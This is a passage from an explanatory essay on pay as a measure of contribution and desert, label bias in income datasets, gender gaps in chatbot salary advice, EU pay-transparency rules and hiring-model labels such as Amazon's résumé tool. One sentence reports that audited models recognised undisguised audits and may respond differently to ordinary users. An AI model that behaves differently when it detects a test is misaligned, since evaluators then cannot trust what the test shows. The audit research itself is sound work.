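If every worker faced the same e, pay would understate everyone's contribution by the same proportion and still rank people correctly. The ranking fails when one group finds it harder to leave. Ransom and Oaxaca (2010), in *New Market Power Models and Sex Differences in Pay*, studied a grocery chain and inferred e from how strongly quitting varied with wages across job titles. They estimated about 2.7 for men and 1.5 for women. By the formula, men would receive 73 per cent of their marginal product and women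 60 per cent, so a woman who contributed as much as a man would earn 82 per cent of his pay. This is one company, and people quit for reasons besides wages, so the estimates do not apply to the whole economy. But they show how ordinary profit-seeking can produce a biased label even if no employer thinks that women do worse work.

Even a wage equal to MRP measures contribution only in a narrow sense. MRP counts what customers pay the firm, so it omits the harm a factory does to a river and the benefit a vaccine brings to people who never bought it. MRP also depends on how scarce a skill is. If thousands more people train as nurses, hospitals give the additional nurses less urgent work, and MRP falls for every equally skilled nurse, including those whose work hasn't changed.

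Marginal productivity is also hard to apply to teams. Suppose two people carry a piano upstairs for $100, and neither could do it alone. If either stays home, the revenue is zero, so each has a marginal product of $100. The firm can't pay each of them $100, and marginal productivity gives no reason to prefer any particular split. Clark's theory works best for large numbers of interchangeable workers, whom an employer can add one at a time.

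Economists have had little reason to doubt pay as a measurement. Dell and Rambachan (2026) observe in *The Measurement Revolution?* that economists have favoured quantities they can observe directly, such as prices and employment, and have given construct validity less attention than psychometricians have. Pay can also be observed directly, and a payroll record is usually good evidence of it, but not necessarily of what a worker contributes.

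### Whether contribution would amount to desert

Even if all of Clark's conditions held and everyone earned their marginal product, it would take a further moral premise to conclude that everyone earned what they deserved. Fiorito and Vatiero point out that Clark never explicitly called productivity an adequate standard of justice, though Clark is often credited with that premise. Clark was answering the socialist charge that employers rob workers of what they produce, and thought society's right to exist in its present form depended on the answer. Clark treated whether it is just to pay people their product as an ethical question outside the book's scope.

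The economist Gregory Mankiw does assert the premise. In *Defending the One Percent*, Mankiw (2013) imagines a society where everyone earns the same until an entrepreneur invents something everybody wants. Each buyer gains from the purchase, or would not make it, and the entrepreneur becomes rich. Mankiw thinks it would be wrong to treat the resulting inequality as a fault that the state should correct. He proposes a principle of "just deserts", under which people should receive compensation "congruent with their contributions". He argues that everyone would already receive such compensation in a competitive economy without public goods or side effects on third parties.

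Some critics reject the factual half of this argument. Robert Solow, whose reply appears in Equitable Growth's *Evening Must-Read*, objected that Mankiw writes as if the richest 1 per cent were mainly innovators whose products benefit the world. The essay *Just Deserts?* disputes the theory of marginal productivity and stresses bargaining power. It warns that focusing on flagrant cases of people gaming the system can distract from deeper conflicts over who gets what.

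In *The Ethics of Competition* (1923), Frank Knight, a founder of the Chicago school of economics, accepted that competition tends to pay for productive services at their marginal value but denied that this made the payments just. Income goes to whoever owns a productive capacity, and Knight traced ownership to inheritance, luck and effort, probably in that order of importance. Only effort looks like a basis for desert. The value of a capacity also depends on what buyers happen to want and how much money they have, so a singer whose style goes out of fashion earns less for the same performance.

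Friedrich Hayek reached a similar view while defending markets. In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), he used "merit" for the praiseworthiness of a person's conduct and "value" for what the results are worth to others. A fine voice has value even if its owner did nothing to acquire it, and hard, honourable work on a project has merit even if the project fails. Hayek wanted pay to reflect value. Paying for merit would require somebody to judge each person's efforts and motives, which he thought impracticable and dangerous to freedom.

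A defender of Mankiw can reply that people may deserve rewards for achievements that rest partly on luck, as the fastest runner deserves the medal despite not choosing their lung capacity. The comparison has some force, but a race, unlike market pay, has a standard of success that everyone knows beforehand and that does not change when spectators lose interest. Knight and Hayek seem right that contribution does not establish desert without a separate argument. Hayek's view is especially telling because he was a committed defender of market pay and saw no need to call it deserved.

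A developer who trains a model on pay to find "deserving" people assumes that pay equals contribution and that contribution equals desert. Which assumption is in doubt depends on how the differences in pay arose.

### How history enters a pay record

Unequal schooling mostly affects the second assumption. A person who attended a poor school may produce less as an adult, and a lower wage can then measure that person's contribution accurately. *School Quality and Black-White Relative Earnings* (Card and Krueger, 1992) compared men born in 18 American states with segregated schools. It combined census earnings with records of class sizes, teachers' pay and the length of the school year for Black and white schools. Improvements in the relative quality of Black schools explained about 20 per cent of the narrowing of the earnings gap between Black and white men from 1960 to 1980. Pay in 1960 therefore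 partly reflected what state governments had spent on children decades before.

Differences between groups can arise even without an unjust starting point. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (Pokharel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) models two identical groups whose members are either "high" or "low" types, which represent something like earning potential. A college with too few places admits high types first and treats the groups alike. Attending it raises a person's chance of staying or becoming a high type, and each generation passes its position on to the next. Chance alone pushes the groups apart from time to time, but the differences fade on average. If members of the leading group also get a slight boost, for example through better contacts, a difference that began by chance can become permanent. The model shows that accurate, even-handed selection at every step can still produce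 a lasting gap that neither group did anything to deserve. It contains no pay data, so it cannot show how much of any real gap arose this way.

Discrimination in hiring can open a gap between a person's pay and what they are able to contribute. *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) reports a correspondence study in which researchers sent about 83,000 fictitious applications for entry-level jobs to 108 of the largest American companies. Employers contacted about 23 per cent of applicants with distinctively Black names and 25 per cent of those with distinctively white names, a difference of 2.1 percentage points. The researchers assigned the names at random, so differences in qualifications cannot explain the result.

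The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The average difference between men and women was close to zero, although some firms favoured men and others favoured women. The experiment measured only the first response to an application, so it does not show the effect on pay. But someone who misses a first job also misses the experience that would have raised their later wages, and their pay record includes the lower wages but not the reason for them.

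Occupations done mostly by women also tend to pay less than those done mostly by men, even when they need similar education and skill. Employers may fill the best-paid jobs with men first, or they may pay less for work once women do it. Levanon, England and Allison tested these two explanations in *Occupational Feminization and Pay* (2009), using US census data from 1950 to 2000. They followed each occupation over time, which removes the influence of any permanent feature of the job, and checked whether changes in the share of women came before or after changes in pay. They found substantial evidence that pay fell after women entered and little evidence for the opposite order.

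*The New York Times* drew on this work in 2016 and reported that median hourly pay in recreation jobs, such as running parks and camps, fell by 57 percentage points as the field went from mostly male to mostly female. This drop is unusually large, and demand for a job could still fall at the same time as women enter it. If the general finding is right, however, pay can diverge from contribution for everyone in an occupation, including men. A model that uses occupation as a feature would learn this lower valuation as if it were a fact about the work.

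When employers keep women out of some occupations, more women compete for the remaining ones, which can lower the MRP there, just as it falls for the additional nurses. The wage may then equal MRP and still result from exclusion.

Parenthood leads to a pay gap between men and women who start out with similar earnings. In *Dynamics of the Gender Gap for Young Professionals in the Financial and Corporate Sectors*, Bertrand, Goldin and Katz (2010) studied people who completed an MBA at the University of Chicago between 1990 and 2006. Men and women had nearly identical earnings at first, but a decade later the women earned a little over half as much as the men. Differences in courses and grades, career breaks and weekly hours accounted for most of the gap, and the breaks and shorter hours were largely associated with having children.

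Goldin has argued that the underlying cause of the gender pay gap is that some jobs reward long or unpredictable hours. Suppose that each partner in a couple can take an on-call job for $150,000 or a flexible one for $90,000, and that one of them must be free to collect the children. The couple earns $60,000 more if one partner takes the on-call job than if both take flexible ones. If custom means that partner is usually the man, pay records will show a large gap between equally able men and women. Whether this gap counts as label bias depends on what the label is meant to measure. Clients may value a lawyer who answers at midnight, so the premium for being on call may reflect contribution. But it would be a poor measure of talent, and it leaves out the other partner's work at home, which makes the on-call job possible.

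Unpaid household work enters a pay record as zero. In *Accounting for Household Production in the National Accounts* (2012), Bridgman and colleagues at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis valued cooking, cleaning, childcare and similar tasks at the wage of a domestic worker. Including them would have raised American gross domestic product by 26 per cent in 2010, when women spent about 26 hours a week on such work and men about 17. The figure depends on the wage chosen, and a domestic worker's wage may itself be low because women do most of the work. But recording the work as zero also assigns it a value, and that value is harder to defend. A parent who leaves a $40,000 job to look after children no longer has any recorded income, while a nanny who did the same work for another family would have a salary.

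### Hours, occupation and choice

A common reply is that most of the difference in pay between men and women disappears once researchers compare people with similar jobs, hours and experience. To test this, economists split the gap into two parts, a method named after Oaxaca and Blinder:

average log pay of men − average log pay of women = (X_m − X_f)β_m + X_f(β_m − β_f)

X_m and X_f are the groups' average characteristics, such as years of experience, and β_m and β_f are the rates at which the labour market rewards those characteristics in men and women. The first term on the right is the "explained" part, which arises because men and women have different characteristics. The second is the "unexplained" part, which arises because the same characteristics bring men and women different pay.

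*The Gender Wage Gap* (Blau and Kahn, 2017) applies this method to full-time workers. The data come from a survey that follows the same families for decades and so records actual work experience, which researchers using most other surveys have to estimate from age. In 2010 women's average hourly pay was 79.3 per cent of men's. Adjusting for education, experience, region and race raised the ratio only to 82.1 per cent. Also adjusting for occupation, industry and union membership raised it to 91.6 per cent. Occupation alone accounted for a third of the original gap and industry for 18 per cent. Education narrowed the gap, since the women had slightly more of it. The full set of controls left 38 per cent of the gap unexplained.

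The reply is therefore right that women with the same kind of job and the same experience as men earn much closer to what men earn than the headline ratio suggests. The remaining 8.4 per cent gap is not necessarily all discrimination, because some of it may come from differences that the survey did not record.

The counter-reply is that a control variable can itself reflect discrimination. Imagine a firm with 100 men and 100 equally able women, where managers earn $80,000 and assistants $40,000. The firm makes 50 of the men managers but only 20 of the women, because it refuses to promote 30 women it would have promoted if they were men. Men earn $60,000 on average and women $48,000, a gap of 20 per cent. Controlling for job title reduces the gap to zero, since every manager earns the same and so does every assistant. The adjustment hides the discrimination because it treats job title, which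 is partly a result of that discrimination, as a characteristic of the women.

Neither side can settle the dispute by adding more controls, because the right controls depend on what is being measured. If the construct is what people currently contribute, job title may be a reasonable control, because the 30 women work as assistants and produce what assistants produce. If the construct is ability or merit, controlling for job title assumes that titles already reflect merit, which is the point in dispute. (Laws on equal work have their own tests, which compare what jobs require.) Calling shorter hours a "choice" also requires care, because a person who prefers them and one who accepts them because nobody else will collect the children have identical records.

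### From a pay gap to a label gap

Machine-learning datasets often reduce pay to a yes-or-no label, which changes the apparent size of a pay gap. Suppose that two groups contribute equally and that pay in the first group equals contribution. Pay is lognormal, a common approximation in which the logarithm of pay follows a bell curve, with a median of $40,000 and a standard deviation of 0.6 on the log scale. Everyone in the second group receives 10 per cent less than an equal contributor in the first, so the second group's median is $36,000. The share of a group above a cut-off t is

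P(pay > t) = 1 − Φ((ln t − ln m)/0.6)

where m is the group's median and Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given point.

| Cut-off | First group above it | Second group above it | Difference | Second-group contributors above the cut-off who get the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | 78.3% | 72.8% | 5.5 points | 7% |
| $38,000 | 53.4% | 46.4% | 7.0 points | 13% |
| $50,000 | 35.5% | 29.2% | 6.3 points | 18% |
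| $100,000 | 6.3% | 4.4% | 1.9 points | 30% |

With the threshold at $50,000, the label is wrong for people in the second group whose contribution is worth between $50,000 and about $55,600. They contribute enough to meet the threshold, but they are paid a tenth less than their contribution is worth, so their earnings fall below it. They make up 6.3 per cent of their group, so in the notation used earlier the average construct gap is 0 for the first group and −0.063 for the second. A model that predicted the label perfectly would find every high contributor in the first group and miss 18 per cent of those in the second.

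The two right-hand columns show that as the cut-off rises from $38,000 to $100,000, the difference in percentage points shrinks, as it would on Adult, but the proportion of high contributors whom the label misses more than doubles. The $100,000 label is the worst in the table for high contributors in the second group, though a developer who checked only the difference in rates could conclude that it was the fairest.

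If we knew that the second group's pay was exactly 10 per cent too low, we could correct the error by setting that group's cut-off at $45,000. In practice, people dispute the size of the underpayment. If it were Blau and Kahn's adjusted gap of 8.4 per cent, 30.2 per cent of the second group would pass the $50,000 cut-off, and the label would understate the group's share by about 5 points. If it were their unadjusted gap of 20.7 per cent, only 22.4 per cent would pass, and the error would be about 13 points. The pay data fit both estimates of the underpayment equally well.

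### Fair pay and fair prediction

In *Fairness Preferences, Actual and Hypothetical*, Peng, Naecker and colleagues (2020) study crowdworkers, who do small online tasks such as labelling data for machine learning. They draw a formal parallel between paying people fairly and predicting fairly, in which pay corresponds to a model's prediction and the work a person actually did corresponds to the true outcome.

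| Criterion for pay | Criterion for predictions |
|---|---|
| Pay does not depend on group | Demographic parity |
| Among people who did the same work, pay does not depend on group | Equal opportunity, in a strict form that covers every outcome |
| Among people with the same pay, the work done does not depend on group | Sufficiency, which is closely related to calibration |

An employer who sets pay is in effect using imperfect evidence to estimate what a worker did. Researchers who use income as a label in a dataset treat that estimate as the truth.

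Peng and colleagues apply a well-known impossibility result to pay. If pay depends on measured output, output is an imperfect measure of labour and the groups differ in how much they work, the second and third criteria cannot both hold. Suppose that 60 per cent of group A and 40 per cent of group B worked hard, and that a check that is right 90 per cent of the time decides who gets a bonus. Hard workers in both groups have a 90 per cent chance of the bonus, so people who did the same work receive the same treatment. But 93 per cent of the people with bonuses in A worked hard, compared with 86 per cent in B, so people in A did more work on average than people in B with the same pay.

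The conflict disappears when the groups work equally hard. If half of each group worked hard, the same check would satisfy both criteria, along with demographic parity. The result therefore does not justify paying equally productive groups differently, as in the lognormal example. It applies only when labour differs between the groups, and finding out whether it does requires measuring labour by something other than pay.

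More accurate measurement brings the two criteria closer together, but some conflict remains as long as there is any error. Peng and colleagues take up an old suggestion to ask people which compromise they would accept. They planned to have 1,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, spend an hour transcribing handwriting and then choose between ways of dividing a bonus. The vote would affect real payments for half of the workers and be hypothetical for the rest. Half of each group would also see how much each scheme would pay across the whole workforce. The paper reports no results. Such a vote could show which rule workers consider fair, but the organisers would still have to apply that rule to measurements of the transcriptions, which may contain errors.

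## Salary advice from chatbots: going pay as deserved pay

Pay can serve as a measure of worth even when it isn't a column in a dataset. A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next word. That text includes job adverts, salary surveys and forum posts about earnings, so the model learns roughly what employers pay for a given job in a given city. When a user asks what salary to request, the model answers with a single figure. The user may read this figure as what they are worth, although the text it is based on mostly records what other people were paid.

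OpenAI's *ChatGPT and the price of work* reports nearly 3 million messages a day about wages, compensation or earnings in the United States alone.

### What the audits found

Researchers test salary advice by asking a model the same question many times and changing only one detail, such as the user's pronouns. In *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern*, Geiger, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2024) invented a recent graduate about to join Google as a programme manager near San Francisco. They varied the graduate's pronouns, university and degree subject, and wrote each prompt from both the employee's and the employer's point of view. In June 2024 they sent 395,200 queries to four versions of ChatGPT. When the employee asked for an opening offer, every version recommended more for "he/him" than for "she/her", by about $1,000 or 1 per cent. When the employer asked, no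 version showed a significant difference between "he" and "she".

Other details in the prompt affected the recommended salary more. One version of ChatGPT recommended $22,907 more on average when advising the employee than when advising the employer. Compared with a prompt that named no subject, a computer science degree added about $6,000 and a history degree subtracted about $12,600. Naming Hogwarts, the fictional school in Harry Potter, added about $1,400, slightly more than naming Northwestern University. Geiger and colleagues chose the task partly because it has no correct answer, since an opening offer also depends on how hard someone wants to bargain. They treat their results as grounds for concern but do not certify ChatGPT as biased or fair.

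*Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues, 2025) tested other traits as well as gender. Imaginary users introduced themselves with a phrase such as "I am a female" or "I am a refugee" and asked what salary to request for a junior or senior job in Denver. The study covered five fields and repeated each question 30 times. Of 400 comparisons between personas, 111 showed significant differences, compared with about 20 expected by chance at the usual 5 per cent threshold. The same kinds of persona made almost no difference when the models took a general knowledge test, with 5 significant results in 720 comparisons.

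The researchers then combined the personas with the highest average salaries into one and those with the lowest into another. The recommended salary was significantly higher for a "male Asian expatriate" than for a "female Hispanic refugee" in 35 of 40 tests. This result shows that the differences can add up, but it exaggerates what a typical user would encounter because the researchers picked the extremes. Few people would state all of these facts in one question, though a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations may already have them.

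The gender gap has persisted in newer models. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) registered their hypotheses and then sent 80,000 queries to four models. Only first names and pronouns indicated gender. All four models recommended higher salaries for men, but the gap differed tenfold between models. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five mostly older models to estimate salaries from 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions with the same work history, education and skills. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates on average.

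| Audit | Models tested | Salary difference |
|---|---|---|
| Geiger and colleagues | Two versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o | About $1,000 more for men when the employee asked |
| Sorokovikova and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o Mini, Mixtral 8x22B, Qwen 2.5 Plus | 111 of 400 comparisons between personas significant |
| Born and colleagues | GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B | From $1,594 (Llama) to $15,915 (Claude) more for men |
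| Keita and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek, Llama, Mistral | 0.98% to 2.82% more for men |

The audits used different jobs and differently worded questions, so the larger dollar gaps in 2026 do not show that models have become more biased since 2024. None of these audits covers the models released in the autumn of 2026.

### Prediction, stereotype or wording

A model could recommend less to women because it accurately predicts that employers pay them less. It could also exaggerate the real difference in line with a stereotype, or react to accidents of wording that have little to do with either. To tell these apart, let g be the real pay gap between comparable men and women in an occupation and m the gap in the model's advice. A researcher could measure both in many occupations and fit the line

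m = a + bg

If the chatbot predicts pay accurately, the gap in its advice (m) equals the gap in actual pay (g), so a = 0 and b = 1. A stereotype that exaggerates the pay gap would make m larger than g, especially in jobs that people associate with men. If the gap in advice comes from the wording of the question, m will change when the researcher rephrases the question without changing its meaning. Because the audits hold qualifications constant, g should be an adjusted gap, such as Blau and Kahn's 8.4 per cent, rather than the raw difference between all men and all women.

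Studies comparing models with official pay data mostly find that models understate the pay gap. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, Van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025) had four models invent over 1.5 million workers in 41 American occupations. In the occupations with usable official data, men typically earned $7,592 a year more than women. The typical gap among the invented workers was zero in three of the models and $750 in the fourth, Gemini 2.5. *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin* (2024), which asked models to recommend salaries in 16 occupations, also found smaller gaps than in the official figures, as did *The Unequal Opportunities of Large Language Models* (2023) for two early models.

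These results suggest that the models neither predict pay gaps accurately nor exaggerate them, but only for the models and tasks tested. The official gaps do not adjust for experience, so we would expect the models' gaps to be somewhat smaller. Inventing a worker is also a different task from advising one. The $15,915 gap might well exceed the real difference between equally qualified candidates, but Born and colleagues did not compare their results with pay data.

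The researchers also looked for stereotypes by asking the models to rank 25 terms that a candidate could negotiate, and asking 500 American adults to rate how strongly each term suggested a breadwinner or a caregiver. The models ranked remote work and parental leave higher for women, and stock options and relocation assistance higher for men. Across all 25 terms, these differences were strongly correlated with the adults' ratings (0.71 in absolute value).

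This fits the stereotype explanation, but it would also fit accurate prediction if women on average care more about flexibility. Born and colleagues reply that applying a group's average to someone who has said nothing about their own preferences is discriminatory, even if the average is right. That is a good objection to the advice, but it doesn't explain the pattern, and they acknowledge that they cannot tell from their design whether it comes from the training text, later training or something else.

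The evidence on wording is more direct. Keita and colleagues' male and female résumés differed in descriptive words as well as names. For example, the male version used "decisive" where the female version used "empathetic". For 300 résumés, they swapped these descriptions between the male and female names. The male-coded words raised the salary estimate in all eight combinations of model and recruiter role tested, while a male name, title and pronouns raised it in four. Where the name had a detectable effect, it accounted for a third to three fifths of the gap. An audit that changes names and descriptions together therefore overstates the effect of the name.

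The results of Geiger and colleagues also suggest that a prompt's wording affects the advice, since a woman's market pay is the same whether she or her employer asks. In *What's in a Name?* (2024), suggested pay for a security guard ranged from $28,683 for names typical of white men to $29,533 for names typical of Black women, the reverse of the usual pay gap. When the prompt also gave a reference figure, the average suggestion was about $45,000 for every group.

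Audits of other decisions show how much results can depend on the method. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, varied applicants' names in hiring, lending and medical triage, and none of their 36 planned comparisons was significant. Being listed first gave an applicant an advantage as large as any demographic effect they measured. The models also identified undisguised audits nearly every time, so they may respond differently to ordinary users.

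No study has combined current models, many equivalent wordings and data on real offers to comparable men and women, all of which a full test would need. Wording clearly affects the size of the gap and can remove it. But if the effects of wording were random, they would favour women about as often as men, so they cannot easily explain why all four models that Born and colleagues tested recommended higher salaries for men.

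### Equal advice, unequal occupations

A model that gave men and women identical salary figures could still undervalue work done mostly by women. Van der Linden and colleagues found that all four models they tested ranked occupations by salary much as the official data do, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.80. They conclude that the models largely treat salary as a property of the occupation. If pay in an occupation fell because women entered it, as Levanon, England and Allison found, such a model would give everyone the lower figure. An audit that swaps names would find no bias, because the construct gap would be the same for a man and a woman in that job. The gap would appear only in a comparison between occupations.

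### Why an applicant needs the market figure

The best argument for quoting market pay is that applicants need to know what employers will pay. Someone who asks for $50,000 when a job usually pays $60,000 may lose $10,000 a year, and later percentage rises will start from the lower figure. Asking for $90,000 because the work deserves it may lose them the offer. OpenAI points out that asking about pay can be awkward or risky and that informal networks spread the information unequally. A free estimate should therefore be most useful to people who have no well-placed friends to ask. A chatbot that replaced the going rate with a moral judgement would leave them worse prepared than their competitors.

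The argument is sound, but it supports telling everyone the same rate for the same job. Suppose an employer typically pays men $60,000 and women $57,000 for the same work. A woman who asks what salary to request needs to know that the employer is willing to pay $60,000. A prediction of $57,000 might be closer to what she will receive, but asking for that amount makes it more likely that she will be paid it. Her salary may then appear in the surveys and posts that later models learn from.

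Market pay is a poor measure of what anyone deserves because it can change when neither the worker nor the work does, as with the nurses in the previous section. Sorokovikova and colleagues set their questions in Denver partly because technology companies push up salaries around San Francisco, and moving there doesn't make anyone more deserving. Treating market pay as deserved pay requires both assumptions examined earlier, that pay matches contribution and that contribution determines what someone deserves. A chatbot could avoid the confusion by writing "employers here usually pay about $60,000" instead of "you should earn $60,000".

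### Job evaluation, a measure that does not start from pay

The European Union's 2023 Pay Transparency Directive uses a different standard. It requires equal pay for men and women who do the same work or work of equal value, with value based on skills, effort, responsibility, working conditions and any other factors relevant to the job. It also prohibits employers from undervaluing soft skills.

Employers usually apply such criteria through job evaluation. Evaluators first describe what each job involves, without regard to who does it. They then score the job on each factor and combine the scores into a total:

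V = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + w₄s₄

Each s is a job's score on one factor, and each w is that factor's weight. Jobs with similar totals count as work of equal value, and their pay is compared only after that is established. The table gives hypothetical scores out of 100 for two jobs with the same employer.

| | Nursery assistant | Warehouse worker |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | 60 | 50 |
| Effort | 55 | 70 |
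| Responsibility | 75 | 45 |
| Working conditions | 40 | 65 |
| Total with equal weights | 57.5 | 57.5 |
| Total with 30% each for effort and conditions, 20% each for the rest | 55.5 | 59.5 |

With equal weights, the two jobs have the same value. If the nursery assistants are mostly women on €26,000 and the warehouse workers mostly men on €31,000, the employer has to justify the difference. Market pay can be part of the justification. In *Enderby* (1993), which compared speech therapists with pharmacists in Britain's National Health Service, the European Court of Justice accepted that a shortage of candidates could justify a pay difference, but only the part the shortage explained.

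The last row shows the main weakness of job evaluation. The result depends on the weights, and no fact about the jobs settles what those should be. Some employers choose the weights that best reproduce their existing pay. If the warehouse workers already earn more, the second set of weights will fit better, and the evaluation will appear to justify the difference it was supposed to test. Treiman and Hartmann warned of this in *Women, Work, and Wages* (1981), a report for the US National Research Council. Choosing weights this way creates the same construct gap as training a model on salaries, because pay is again the label.

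Bias can also enter through the scores. In 1968 Ford graded the women who sewed car seats at its Dagenham factory as less skilled production workers. They went on strike, but Ford moved them to the higher grade only after another strike in 1984. Evaluators may also let a job's current salary influence their scores. Schwab and Grams (1985) tested this in *Sex-Related Errors in Job Evaluation* by showing compensation specialists the same job with different pay and different shares of women. The specialists scored the job higher when they saw higher pay, but the share of women made no clear difference.

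Job evaluation is still the better measure for this purpose, because workers can inspect and challenge its factors and weights, which they cannot do with a chatbot's figure. But it rates jobs rather than the people in them, so it cannot show who works hardest. It also does not resolve Knight's objection that skill itself may come from luck.

### The Directive since June 2026

The Directive also gives applicants a better source of market information than a chatbot's estimate. Employers must tell them the starting salary or its range in time to negotiate, and may not ask what they earned before. Larger employers must report their gender pay gaps. If the average pay of men and women in the same category of work differs by at least 5 per cent, and the employer neither justifies the difference nor corrects it within six months, it must review pay jointly with workers' representatives. (An employer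 that set salaries from estimates like those in Keita and colleagues' audit could create a gap of 1 to 3 per cent without ever reaching that threshold.)

Member states had until 7 June 2026 to write these rules into national law, but most missed the deadline. Euractiv's *Règles de transparence salariale* reported in September that only Greece, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovakia had done so in full. Belgium, Estonia and Poland had adopted some of the rules, and 13 countries were still working on bills. Spain followed with a decree that took effect on 19 November, according to *EU Pay Transparency Directive*, a briefing by the law firm Littler. The first pay gap reports, from employers with at least 150 workers, are not due until June 2027, so it is too early to tell whether the Directive has changed what employers pay for work of equal value.

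## Hiring models: past hires and ratings as a measure of merit

To choose among applicants, an employer needs a measure of the people, whereas job evaluation measures the value of a job regardless of who holds it. Developers of hiring software usually take this measure of people from the employer's own records of whom it hired, how managers rated them, how long they stayed and who was promoted. Most of these records exist only because someone at the firm made a judgement about the person.

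### Defining a good employee

*Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) explains how each step of building a model from past data can lead to unintended discrimination. The first step is to decide what to predict. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015) summarised the argument for the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces US employment discrimination law. It explains that a computer cannot look for "good" applicants until someone defines "good" as a specific property that the firm can measure. Reasonable people will disagree about the definition, and each one may exclude different groups. Barocas and Selbst therefore want designers to consider those effects when they choose a definition.

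The table compares five common choices.

| Label | What it captures | What it adds or leaves out | Who has no label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired | Recruiters' opinion of an applicant | Adds recruiters' prejudices and the applicant's decision to accept; leaves out all actual work | People who never applied |
| Manager's rating | Work that a supervisor noticed | Adds the supervisor's standards and sympathies | Everyone the firm didn't hire |
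| Tenure | Willingness to stay | Adds commuting distance, childcare and outside offers; leaves out quality of work | Everyone the firm didn't hire; current staff have only a partial record |
| Sales | Revenue from a person's customers | Adds the luck of territory and shifts; leaves out help given to colleagues | Everyone the firm didn't hire, and staff who don't sell |
| Promotion | Managers' forecast of performance in a higher job | Adds the number of vacancies and who pushes for them | Everyone the firm didn't hire, and staff who left early |

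Past hiring decisions are a convenient label because a firm has one for every applicant, but they record opinions that recruiters formed before the person had done any work. They also leave out people who never applied. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, point out that if women know not to apply to a certain firm, its treatment of those who do apply can look fair. They also describe a company that trains a model on performance reviews and then checks the model's fairness against other reviews from the same managers. The check cannot detect bias in the reviews because the same bias will be in both sets.

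Tenure and sales also reflect things other than merit, though they look more objective. Someone who leaves after a year for a better job has the same tenure as someone dismissed after a year, and a salesperson on the busy Saturday shift will outsell an equally skilled colleague who works on Tuesdays. Barocas and Selbst give the example of Evolv, a company that predicted staff turnover. Evolv found that the distance between home and work was one of the best predictors, but left it out of the model because American neighbourhoods are racially segregated. That was a careful decision, but it didn't change the label, and other features related to where people lived could still stand in for distance.

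A label also needs a comparison group. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) describes the method of pymetrics, a company that screens applicants with online games. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random profiles in its database. The people in those profiles have not failed at the job, and some would be good at it.

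This design can create bias even at a firm that has always hired fairly. Suppose that 90 per cent of the employees are men because few women applied, that half of the random profiles belong to men, and that there are as many random profiles as employees. Then 64 per cent of the men in the training data are employees, compared with 17 per cent of the women, and any feature that reveals gender will look like a sign of merit. Developers have to counteract this, and pymetrics tried to remove such disparities from each model.

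### Amazon's résumé tool

The best-known hiring model is one that Amazon abandoned. Most public information about it comes from *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report that drew on conversations with five people familiar with the project. The team began work in 2014 and grew to about a dozen people in Edinburgh. They built 500 models, each for a particular type of job and location, and trained them to recognise some 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The tool rated applicants from one to five stars.

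By 2015 Amazon had realised that the scores for software developers and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two all-women's colleges. They gave little weight to skills common among IT applicants, such as writing code, and favoured verbs that male engineers used more often, such as "executed" and "captured".

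Amazon made the models neutral to the terms it had found, but they could still pick up others. It had disbanded the team by the start of 2017. Besides showing gender bias, the tool often recommended unqualified people, and its results were close to random. Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at the recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates.

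The usual explanation is that Amazon's recruiters had favoured men and the models copied them. Dastin's slightly different explanation is that most of the résumés from the previous ten years came from men. But a shortage of women does not by itself cause a model to penalise them. If 9,000 men and 1,000 women apply and the firm hires 10 per cent of each, the word "women's" on a résumé does not help predict who gets the job. A penalty could arise if women were hired at a lower rate, or if the models compared the firm's staff with a group that had a larger share of women. Dastin does not say what outcome the models learned to predict, so either is possible.

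Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, suggest a rival explanation: the models may have lacked information about skills that mattered for the job and were correlated with gender. Suppose the label fairly records who would do the job well. Long programming experience raises an applicant's chance of doing well from 10 to 40 per cent, and 50 per cent of the male applicants have it but only 30 per cent of the female ones. Then 25 per cent of the men and 19 per cent of the women would do well. A model that has no data on experience but can detect gender will score women 6 points lower than men, including women with long experience. If the developers add experience to the data, the word "women's" no longer helps to predict who would do well, and the penalty disappears.

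Dastin's details fit this explanation fairly well. The models probably lacked relevant information, since they gave more weight to verbs than to coding skills and produced near-random results. But the details do not rule out biased hiring. A skill that nearly every applicant lists cannot distinguish successful applicants from the rest, whether or not the recruiters were biased.

Amazon could have tested the two explanations by retraining the models with better information about skills while leaving the gendered words in. The penalty should shrink towards zero if missing information about skills caused it, but remain if recruiters had turned down women who were as skilled as the men they hired. The gendered words have to stay because a model that cannot detect gender will show no penalty under either explanation. Isley and colleagues found that a model trained on the real scores in their own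 university admissions data slightly favoured women, and that the difference almost vanished when they used a broader set of features.

A penalty that remained after this test would still be ambiguous, because some other skill could be missing from the data. Later job performance would help explain it, because if the women Amazon hired did better than men with similar résumés, recruiters had probably held women to a higher standard. Amazon has not released the data needed for either test. The answer would have affected the remedy, since better information about skills does not correct a biased label.

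### Performance, potential and promotion at one firm

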